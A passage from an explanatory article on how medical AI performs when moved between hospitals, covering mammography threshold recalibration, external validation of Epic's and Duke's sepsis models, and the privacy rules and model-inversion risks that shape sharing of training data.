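5. Do this separately for each machine or software version that produces different scores. For Grampian, Kheiron arrived at 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. There were so few cancers from after the upgrade that it needed 35 more to make the second threshold less dependent on chance.
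6. Test the new thresholds on other women. In Grampian these were the 45,444 visits in the table above.

None of these steps uses the data on which Kheiron trained Mia. Calculating the new threshold requires only local scores and local diagnoses. The software compares each score with the threshold after the model has calculated the score, so changing the threshold doesn't change the model's weights. Despite its name, threshold calibration doesn't improve the calibration of the scores, because it doesn't change them.

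De Vries and colleagues expect many centres would lack the data or expertise to do this themselves, and suggest using national datasets instead. Suppliers may also do the work. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, another British study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres to choose the local threshold, and planned to do the same at any centre in the programme before clinical use.

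In Grampian, the new thresholds spared about 16,000 healthy women a recall, but Mia did not flag 21 cancers that it would have flagged at the old threshold. That is roughly 760 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer not flagged. Most people would probably accept this trade-off if a human also reads every image, since the human may find the cancers that the AI does not flag. The decision would be harder if the AI worked alone.

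Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women (34.1%) with *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after readers have passed a mammogram as clear. The gain is smaller than it looks, because recalling 13% of women at random would have included about 18 of the 138. A recall would also have helped only if further tests had found the tumour, and in some of these women no tumour was visible on the earlier images even in hindsight.

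### What a new threshold cannot repair

A threshold divides a ranked list in two but can't reorder it. In the invented example, H has cancer but scores lower than I, who is healthy, so any threshold that recalls H also recalls I. Mia had the same problem on a larger scale. Even with local thresholds, it recalled 13.0% of women, whereas the British standard for two readers with arbitration is below 9%. A higher threshold would have lowered the recall rate further but missed more cancers. Kheiron itself recommends using Mia together with human readers.

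If the model can't detect the signs of cancer in a new machine's images, or can't interpret those images, the ranking itself gets worse. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, may have found such a case in a Swiss screening programme. They ran a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, it flagged 23.5% of images from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from the Philips machines, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images. A separate, lower threshold for the Philips machines reduced the misses to 8. The researchers concluded that performance on these machines was still poor and that programmes may have to stop using the AI on some machines. They suspect that the product was trained on too few Philips images.

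The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Sensitivity on the Philips machines after resetting was 77.1%, but with so few cancers the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The team also chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. An even lower threshold for the Philips images, where specificity was the highest of the three at 92.0%, would have caught more cancers but caused more false alarms. There were also too few cancers to split, so the researchers tested the thresholds on the same women they had used to choose them.

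Other AI systems can read images from Philips machines. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three in Sweden, and all three separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE images. So a hospital has to test the particular AI on the particular machine, because it can't learn much from results for either one in other combinations.

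The Swiss results also show why a fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise, which causes an obvious increase in recalls, as in Grampian. A fall reduces recalls and workload, so it looks like an improvement until the missed cancers appear as lumps a year or two later.

Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift, but that a substantial change in how machines make images may require retraining. The missing source data become a problem only if the model has to be retrained.

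### Which women and which images to calibrate on

Since the threshold comes from local data, it matters which local data. Schurz and colleagues deliberately chose the wrong ones. They set thresholds for their three AI systems on unrepresentative sets of mammograms, each time matching the radiologists' cancer detection rate, and then applied those thresholds to a representative set. These are the changes compared with a properly chosen threshold, given as the range across the three systems:

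| Threshold set on | Applied to | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |
| GE images | Philips images | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |
| Recent cancers, older healthy images | all | 17% to 19% more | 87% to 130% more |
| Cancers up to age 55, healthy women over 55 | all | 16% to 27% more | 95% to 160% more |
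| All but the densest breasts | all | 6% to 7% more | 27% to 35% more |

The manufacturer mattered most. The third row also largely reflects differences in equipment, because the older and newer images came from different machine models and software versions. A hospital could easily make this mistake by adding recent cancer cases to an archive of older healthy ones.

The last row is the most surprising, since only about 3% of the healthy women's examinations showed breasts in the densest category. Leaving them out did not significantly change the AUROC, but it moved the threshold enough to raise false positives by about a third.

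These mismatches are more extreme than most accidental ones, and the exact percentages apply to Swedish screening. The study also suggests that hospitals with few resources could test on fewer examinations. For one year of screening, a set of 5,201 examinations, made up of all the cancers and five healthy examinations for each, gave much the same results as the full set of about 40,900, once the researchers had corrected for the higher share of cancers.

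The most recent images, however, lack the most reliable labels. Schurz and colleagues recommend following women for three years before counting them as healthy, because shorter follow-up favours the radiologists in the comparison. A hospital that upgrades its machines today would have to wait three years for fully labelled images from the new software, and it may well have upgraded again by then. Schurz and colleagues had to leave the most recent images out of their own study for this reason.

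Kelly and colleagues put speed first and chose a threshold two weeks into the silent trial. They had almost no outcomes by then, so they used the recall rate alone and aimed for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. They met this target at one service, where the AI recalled 6.7% of women and the reader 4.7%. At the other, the AI still recalled 10%, compared with 4.7% for the reader. Choosing a threshold this way seems sensible as an emergency measure after an upgrade, if the service checks it against diagnoses as they come in.

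### When the AI gets the upgrade

Suppliers also update their models. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI reader, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. All the images came from one type of Siemens machine, so the model changed while the equipment stayed the same, the reverse of the Grampian case.

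The newer version performed better, with an AUROC of 0.976 for cancers found at screening, up from 0.949. It gave its highest risk score, 10, to 689 of the 737 cancers, compared with 642 for the older version. The share of all examinations with a score of 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, so a service that sent those to two readers would have had little extra work.

The number of interval cancers scoring 10 barely changed, from 90 of 200 on the old version to 89 on the new. But 24 of the 90 women lost their score of 10, and 23 others gained one. Scores also fell below 10 for eleven of the cancers found at screening, including three where both radiologists had judged the images at least moderately suspicious. A screening service can detect changes like these only by running both versions on the same images and comparing each woman's scores.

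Regulators have rules for updates to an AI product, but in Grampian the scanner's software changed while the AI product stayed the same. De Vries and colleagues therefore want quality assurance to cover equipment changes as well. The recall rate is easiest to monitor because it doesn't require diagnoses, and plotting it for each machine would have revealed the Grampian jump within about a month. Sensitivity is much harder to monitor. Kelly and colleagues' silent trial covered 9,266 women but included only 73 cancers, and the results varied so much from week to week that the team had difficulty telling drift from chance.

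### The British trial

After the thresholds had been reset for Grampian, the health service there tried Mia on current patients in a study called GEMINI. According to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, the AI helped find 11 additional cancers, an increase of 10.4%, and the study's main way of using it would cut workload by up to 31%. The university says the earlier study of past images made this safe by showing where the AI was weak.

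A much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that recruitment had started. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), each centre is randomly assigned one AI tool, and each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first, two people read the images as usual. In the second, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI scores the images first, and those with a low score get one human reader instead of two.

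The researchers will count an AI group as better at finding cancer if it detects at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. Its recall rate may exceed that of ordinary screening by no more than 2 per 1,000. Mia's recall rate in Grampian rose by far more after the upgrade, well over 100 per 1,000, but the two figures are not directly comparable because people make the final decision on every recall in EDITH. If an upgrade raised the AI's scores at one centre, much of the effect would probably appear as extra disagreements for a third reader to settle. An average over 30 centres could also hide a problem at one of them.

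In a separate part of EDITH, towards the end of the trial, the researchers will run the participating AI tools on stored mammograms to find out which works best with each manufacturer's equipment. They also aim to develop a method for monitoring the AI if the programme adopts it nationally. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, and the figures for interval cancers will take about three more years.

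## A change of patients: sepsis alerts from Epic and from Duke

In Grampian, new software on the imaging machines raised the AI's scores while the population of women stayed the same. Sepsis alerts use patients' records instead of images, and the patients differ between hospitals. Hospitals also vary in how ill their patients are, how early their doctors start treatment and even what they count as sepsis.

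Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore use software that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record and alerts staff when the risk is high.

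The best-known example comes from Epic Systems, which sells health record software. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model adds up weighted items from a patient's record to give a score between 0 and 100, and recalculates it several times an hour. Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic did not name the health systems, and the hundreds of hospitals that used the scores had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check whether those patients resembled their own.

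In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of the university's patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), including only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis (33%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

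Epic disputed the study, partly over the threshold. It responded similarly to a later study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, saying that each hospital chooses its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts. That is true, but a lower threshold also gives more alerts, and it can't change the AUROC. Michigan's threshold was already near the bottom of Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

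Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study who might otherwise have been missed. They had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Finding them would have been a real benefit, but the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients.

### What counts as sepsis, and from when

The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and Singh did not think that Epic had miscalculated. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from public health and Medicare authorities, while Epic based its definition on sepsis-related treatment and care. Singh said that Epic's definition used billing codes alone, and considered it imprecise. This is a form of concept shift, because the same patient record can count as sepsis under one definition and not under the other.

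Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition matters. They ran the newer version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. They then compared the same scores with three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
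|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health statistics | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 0.94 for this model, and a critic could just as truthfully report 0.85.

Timing can matter even more. A patient's score changes throughout the stay, and to calculate one AUROC for whole stays, researchers usually take the highest score before some cut-off. Kamran and colleagues tried three cut-offs for the first version of Epic's model, using 77,582 stays at Michigan:

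| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises in sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, which Kamran and colleagues call *label leakage*. The resulting alert can be correct without giving the doctor any new information. Label leakage resembles the shortcut in the pneumonia detector, but the clue is the doctor's behaviour instead of the look of the image.

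Leakage explains only part of the drop. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a stay, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The larger fall for Epic's model, from 0.62 to 0.47, suggests that it relied more on what doctors had already done.

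Alerts also came late in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of Epic's model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis. But within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was only 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

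Many studies use one score per patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but researchers can also assess every prediction separately. Dutta and colleagues did both for the newer Epic model. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction, counting only sepsis within the next eight hours. The per-visit figure is relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert needs the per-prediction figure.

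### Why the model does worse where patients are sicker

Results differ between hospitals even when researchers use the same method. One study compared the performance of the first version of Epic's model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very ill patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

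The AUROC depends on the mix of patients without sepsis, though not on the prevalence of sepsis. Suppose a model ranks a patient with sepsis above another seriously ill patient in 75% of pairs, and above a patient with a minor problem, such as a sprained ankle, in 95% of pairs. At a hospital that tests the model only on seriously ill patients, the AUROC is 0.75. At a second hospital, where 70% of the patients without sepsis have minor problems and the rest are seriously ill, it is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.89. The AUROC is higher at the second hospital because the comparisons are easier, even though the model is no better.

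Dutta and colleagues' real figures are similar. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Emergency patients who went home without being admitted accounted for 68% of all visits. When the researchers grouped predictions by the patient's location at the time and counted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

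### The newer version in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 local visits, using Epic's design and settings. This requires local labels but no patient data from the hospitals where Epic developed the model. Labels are easier to get for sepsis than for breast cancer or melanoma, because a program can apply the Sepsis-3 definition to old records.

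Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) supplied data from large referral hospitals that treat complicated cases. Emory's data came from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth's from a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. To compare the four, the researchers found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in each:

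| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

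The second version was better than the first at every site. The first version, which the hospitals kept running in the background, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Most of the improvement also remained in the test that the first version had failed at Michigan. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, leaving out scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but leaving out those after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75.

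The hospitals still differed after local tuning. With the thresholds in the table, a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at OHSU but not at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. As with the mammography reader, each hospital needs to choose its threshold using data from its own patients. Because every site had tuned the model, Wong and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from the new design.

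The differences in AUROC across sites fit the explanation from the nine-hospital study. The AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department and half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. It was lowest at the two referral hospitals, where patients stayed longer and sepsis more often developed during the stay. But with only four health systems, many other differences could have contributed.

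One of those differences was how quickly staff drew blood. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the sensitivity at the chosen thresholds falls from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

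The study may also have overestimated the model's performance, because doctors could see its alerts. The Sepsis-3 definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics, so a false alarm could be more likely to count as correct if it prompted a doctor to order both. The researchers thought this effect was small, since sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and the hospitals had already been using the model's first version. They still called for local validation and for ways to silence repeated alerts, which would reduce interruptions but couldn't make an individual alert more likely to be right.

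### Epic's tools in the pooled evidence

A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined outside tests of several Epic models. It included 22 studies with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, and no tool scored above 0.79. The scores for Epic's sepsis, unplanned readmission and end-of-life care models all fell below the confidence intervals Epic had reported.

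Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and pointed to Wong and colleagues' paper as independent validation of its current sepsis model. It added that it already advises customers to validate and customise the models locally. The reply is fair for the second version of the sepsis model. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 on the second, so the older results were still relevant. Their paper also found large differences between hospitals.

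The pooled 0.65 is only a rough guide to what any one hospital can expect, because the studies differed in their patients, definitions and methods. The Michigan results alone range from 0.47 to 0.87, depending on which scores are counted.

A model that performs worse than its vendor reported can still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on a sepsis alert in two children's emergency departments. The alert was less accurate than the vendor had reported, but after it was introduced, children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. They also received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though that result was borderline, and the fall in deaths from 6% to 4% could have been due to chance. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in care may also have contributed.

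### Sepsis Watch at four emergency departments in Ohio

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed its own model, Sepsis Watch, and has used it since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence and can therefore use changes over time. Duke trained it on a single hospital's records from October 2014 to December 2015.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. They used 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. Two of the departments belong to hospitals, in Akron and Barberton, and the other two, Green and Wadsworth, stand alone. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives these results:

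| | Akron | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 121,131 | 48,244 | 22,893 | 12,737 |
| Visits with sepsis | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.9 | 55% | 55% | 58% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 24% | 23% | 16% | 20% |

The model did well at all four sites, even though they were in another state and their data came several years after its training data. A single threshold gave similar sensitivity at every site, whereas the second Epic model needed thresholds from 14 to 37. This is good evidence that a given score meant much the same thing in each department, although all four departments belong to the same health system and probably share many care practices.

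Green had the highest AUROC but the lowest positive predictive value, because so few patients there had sepsis. If Summa had required 20% of alerts to be correct at every site, the model would have detected 76% of sepsis cases in Akron but only 27% at Green.

It is harder to say whether the model performed better or worse than it had at Duke. The preprint gives Duke's AUROC as 0.882 on patients held out from the original data and 0.943 on patients from a later period, but its discussion section gives 0.83. Most of the Ohio results fall between the first two figures. Still, there is no sign of a drop like the one from Epic's reported figures to Michigan's.

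### Why 0.63 and 0.92 are not comparable

Duke's Sepsis Watch may well be better than the first version of Epic's model, but comparing Epic's 0.63 at Michigan with Sepsis Watch's 0.92 at Akron can't show by how much.

The patients were very different. The Michigan study followed people admitted to a referral hospital, throughout their stay. The Ohio study included everyone who stayed at least an hour in an emergency department, most of whom soon went home, and counted only the first 36 hours. Dutta and colleagues' results show that this is a much easier test. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 98 AI models from 36 studies, provides a fairer comparison for Sepsis Watch, with a pooled AUROC of 0.87. All four Ohio results exceed this, but by much less than they exceed 0.63.

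The definition of sepsis probably helped Sepsis Watch too. Valan and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis when at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, coincided with a blood culture order and evidence of organ damage. Duke had used essentially the same definition to train the model, so the model had to predict much the same thing in Ohio as it had in training, unlike Epic's first model at Michigan. A definition based on vital signs and laboratory values may also be easier to predict from those measurements. In Massachusetts, Epic's newer model did best under SEP-1, which likewise requires signs of inflammation and organ damage.

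The Ohio test was stricter in one respect than a whole-stay AUROC, because an alert counted as correct only if the patient met the sepsis criteria within the next 12 hours. But Valan and colleagues measured the warning time until the patient met those criteria, not until the first treatment. At 60% sensitivity, it averaged about three and a half to five hours for correctly flagged patients. Sepsis Watch uses medication records as inputs, so some of its alerts may also have come after a doctor had begun to act. Applying the test that reduced the AUROC of Epic's first model to 0.47 would show how many did.

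The evaluators also differed in how independent they were. The Michigan researchers were testing another organisation's product, while the Ohio team included staff from Duke, where the model was developed. The Ohio team used past records, and they say Sepsis Watch still needs to be tested on live patients at Summa.

A closer comparison is between Sepsis Watch at Summa and the second Epic model at MetroHealth, which is in the same part of Ohio. Both evaluations included many emergency patients who went home within hours, and both AUROCs were around 0.92. At 60% sensitivity, 20% of the patients flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis, and 16% to 24% of the alerts at Summa were correct. Most of the apparent gap between Epic and Duke disappears in this comparison, but it doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because the definitions and time windows differed.

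Valan and colleagues attribute Sepsis Watch's success partly to the diversity of Duke's patients, 30% of whom were Black. The model did perform similarly for Black and white patients in Ohio. But Duke trained it at one hospital, while Epic trained its first model at three health systems, so anyone judging by the number of training sites alone would have expected Epic's model to do better. Someone would have to run both models on the same patients with the same rules to separate the effects of the training data, the design and the definition. Valan and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to Epic's model.

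A model can move to another health system without retraining and still rank patients well, as Sepsis Watch did. But the suppliers' figures did not reliably predict where this would happen. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its model, while Michigan's result was 0.63. Epic's range of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version was realistic overall, but only OHSU's result fell inside it. Michigan's was slightly below, and Emory's and MetroHealth's were well above. A hospital could not have learned from any of these figures that it needed a threshold of 14 instead of 37, or how many false alarms its nurses would have to answer.

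## Why training data stay in the hospital, and how models are trained without pooling them

The hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model never saw the patient records it was trained on, which is normal for medical AI. Privacy law is a large part of the reason, but it forbids less than many people assume, and some obstacles to sharing records are unrelated to privacy.

Hospital B may want to repair a model that hospital A trained, but obstacles to sharing records make this harder. Obstacles to keeping records also affect A, which can't retrain on its old cases once it has deleted them.

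### What the GDPR allows

In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 9 prohibits processing health data, with ten exceptions. "Processing" means almost anything one can do with a record, including storing it. The exceptions most useful for medical AI are explicit consent, medical diagnosis and care, the quality and safety of medical devices, and scientific research. The exceptions for device safety and research need a basis in EU or national law, and each country may add its own conditions, so the same transfer can be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

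Under the GDPR's rule of *purpose limitation*, a hospital that collected X-rays to treat patients may not use them for an incompatible purpose. Research with suitable safeguards counts as compatible, and under the GDPR's preamble, research includes technological development and privately funded work. A company's work on a new detector could therefore qualify.

The GDPR allows hospitals to share training data if they meet certain conditions and can prove that they met them. When a hospital lawyer is unsure, the easy choice is to refuse.

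The GDPR is stricter about how long data are kept. A hospital may keep identifiable patient records only for as long as its purposes require. Research is again an exception, and the limit doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. The GDPR sets no fixed number of years, but a hospital that can't name a continuing purpose has to delete the records or make them anonymous.

Some of this may change. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), EU governments agreed in October 2026 that developers should be able to train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they also want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. This is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Hospitals might gain little from the change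 on legitimate interest, because a legitimate interest does not by itself lift the ban on processing health data, and under the current GDPR public authorities can't rely on one when carrying out their tasks.

### Promises to patients

When a hospital relies on consent, that consent covers only the purposes the patient agreed to. Consent to one study at one hospital does not cover sending the images to a company abroad. Patients can also withdraw their consent at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the record, or a model already trained on it, unlawful, but the hospital can no longer rely on that consent to use the record in further training.

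The GDPR also requires hospitals to tell patients, when collecting their data, how long they will keep the data or how they will set that period. A hospital that promised to delete scans after five years will find it hard to justify keeping them for ten just because a model trained on them is still in use.

Consent and retention terms can forbid a hospital both to share patient data and to keep it. These terms are the easiest obstacle to remove because the hospital writes the forms, but changing the forms only helps with data from future patients.

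### De-identified records in the United States

American hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must follow the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which lets them share *de-identified* records freely. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two ways to de-identify records. The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and full-face photographs, as long as it knows of no way to identify someone from what is left. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small.

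The rule therefore forbids sharing only while the records can identify patients, and it sets no date by which a hospital must delete them. However, the US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) acknowledges that de-identified records still carry some risk of identifying patients, and that removing identifiers can make the data less useful.

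The loss can be serious for anyone studying distribution shift. The list of 18 identifiers includes every part of a date except the year. With only the year of each mammogram, de Vries and colleagues could not have traced the jumps in Mia's recall rate to the software upgrades in Grampian.

HIPAA lets hospitals share a *limited data set*, which may keep dates, towns and postal codes, but only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign an agreement that restricts who may use the data and for what, and that forbids identifying or contacting the patients.

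### Access without a copy: the European Health Data Space

The EU is building a new route to health records, the European Health Data Space. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*, the law behind it entered into force in March 2025 and applies from March 2027, with parts following in March 2029. Its text, also on EUR-Lex, describes how a developer will get data:

1. The developer applies to a national *health data access body*, explaining what data it needs, for what purpose and for how long.
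2. The body decides within three months, or six for a complicated application.
3. The body requests the data from the hospitals that hold them. After they arrive, it normally has two months to make them available.
4. The developer gets anonymised records. If it can show that these won't do, it gets *pseudonymised* ones, in which a code replaces the patient's identity and only the body or a trusted third party holds the key.
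5. The developer analyses the pseudonymised records in a *secure processing environment*. TEHDAS's *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025) describes this as a secure digital workspace for authorised users, who export their results at the end.

datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's open data portal, summarises the rule for pseudonymised records as no downloading and no copying. Developers can thus use the records but can't take them to hospital B. A permit lasts up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, and the body must delete the data in the environment within six months of its expiry. It may charge higher fees for the extra years.

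The body may keep the "formula" for a dataset, which is the instructions for reassembling it. But a developer who returns with a new permit might get a different dataset, because patients can opt out at any time and the body generally has to exclude their data from permits it approves afterwards.

The regulation allows personal data to leave the EU, but its conditions make a worldwide collection slow and expensive. The access bodies must store and process personal data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has approved. Other transfers abroad must follow the GDPR and any extra national conditions. The think tank Atlantic Council (2026) puts it more strongly, calling the movement of European data into global pooled datasets "a legal liability", and expects the EU to shift towards data that stay in local, secure environments.

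### Trade secrets and large files

A supplier can also refuse to share training data for commercial reasons. Labelled scans are expensive, and a competitor could use them to build the same product. No law forbids the supplier from publishing details of its data, but its contracts with the hospitals that provided the data might. Even the names of those hospitals can be secret, as they were for Epic's model. This may become less of an obstacle in Europe, because the Health Data Space will require holders of health data to make the data available even where intellectual property rights cover them.

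The size of the data is the smallest of these problems. If each of the 55,916 screening visits in Grampian produced 100 megabytes of images, the full set would be about 5.6 terabytes and take about five days to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A model with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes and would transfer in eight seconds. Transferring the images would be inconvenient but feasible, and staff would probably spend far longer finding them, removing identifiers and checking the result.

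### Whether sending the model protects patients

A trained model is easier to send than the data because it is small and contains no patient files. But its weights depend on the patients it was trained on, so someone may be able to use the weights to infer information about those patients.

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular person's data were used to train a model. Models often make more confident predictions on cases they were trained on. Someone who has a photograph of a neighbour's mole could run it through hospital A's model and check whether the score is unusually close to 0 or 1. If it is, that would suggest the neighbour had been a patient at a skin-cancer clinic. If a model was trained only on people with HIV, a positive result would suggest that the person has HIV.

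On average, a model's confidence may be only a weak clue that a patient's image was in the training data. Suppose a model gives very confident scores to 80 of every 100 training images and 60 of every 100 new images. If half of the people being checked were in the training data, a very confident score would raise the probability that a person was among them from 50% to 57% (80 out of 140). But an unusual patient could be much easier to detect, because a model might be confident about a very rare mole only if it had memorised that image.

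*Reconstruction* goes further and tries to recover the data themselves. It is easiest when someone can see how training on a patient changed the model. Take a simple sepsis model that multiplies each measurement x by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability p. If a training step uses a single patient, with y = 1 for sepsis and y = 0 otherwise, the changes are:

change in each weight = η · (y − p) · x

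change in the constant = η · (y − p)

Here η is the step size. Dividing the first line by the second gives x, even if η and the diagnosis are unknown. For example, if the constant rises by 0.03 and the weights for age, temperature and pulse rise by 2.13, 1.176 and 3.54, the patient was 71 years old, with a temperature of 39.2 °C and a pulse of 118.

A training step that uses 1,000 patients at once reveals only a mixture of their records. Simple division also can't recover records from large networks, but an attacker can search for an image that would have produced the observed change in the model. An attacker who sees no changes can still search for inputs that the finished model scores very confidently, though these often resemble a typical training case more than a real person.

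In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered when a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because the weights may have "absorbed" some of the data. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

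- someone extracts personal data about the training patients directly from the model
- someone obtains such data, deliberately or by accident, by querying it.

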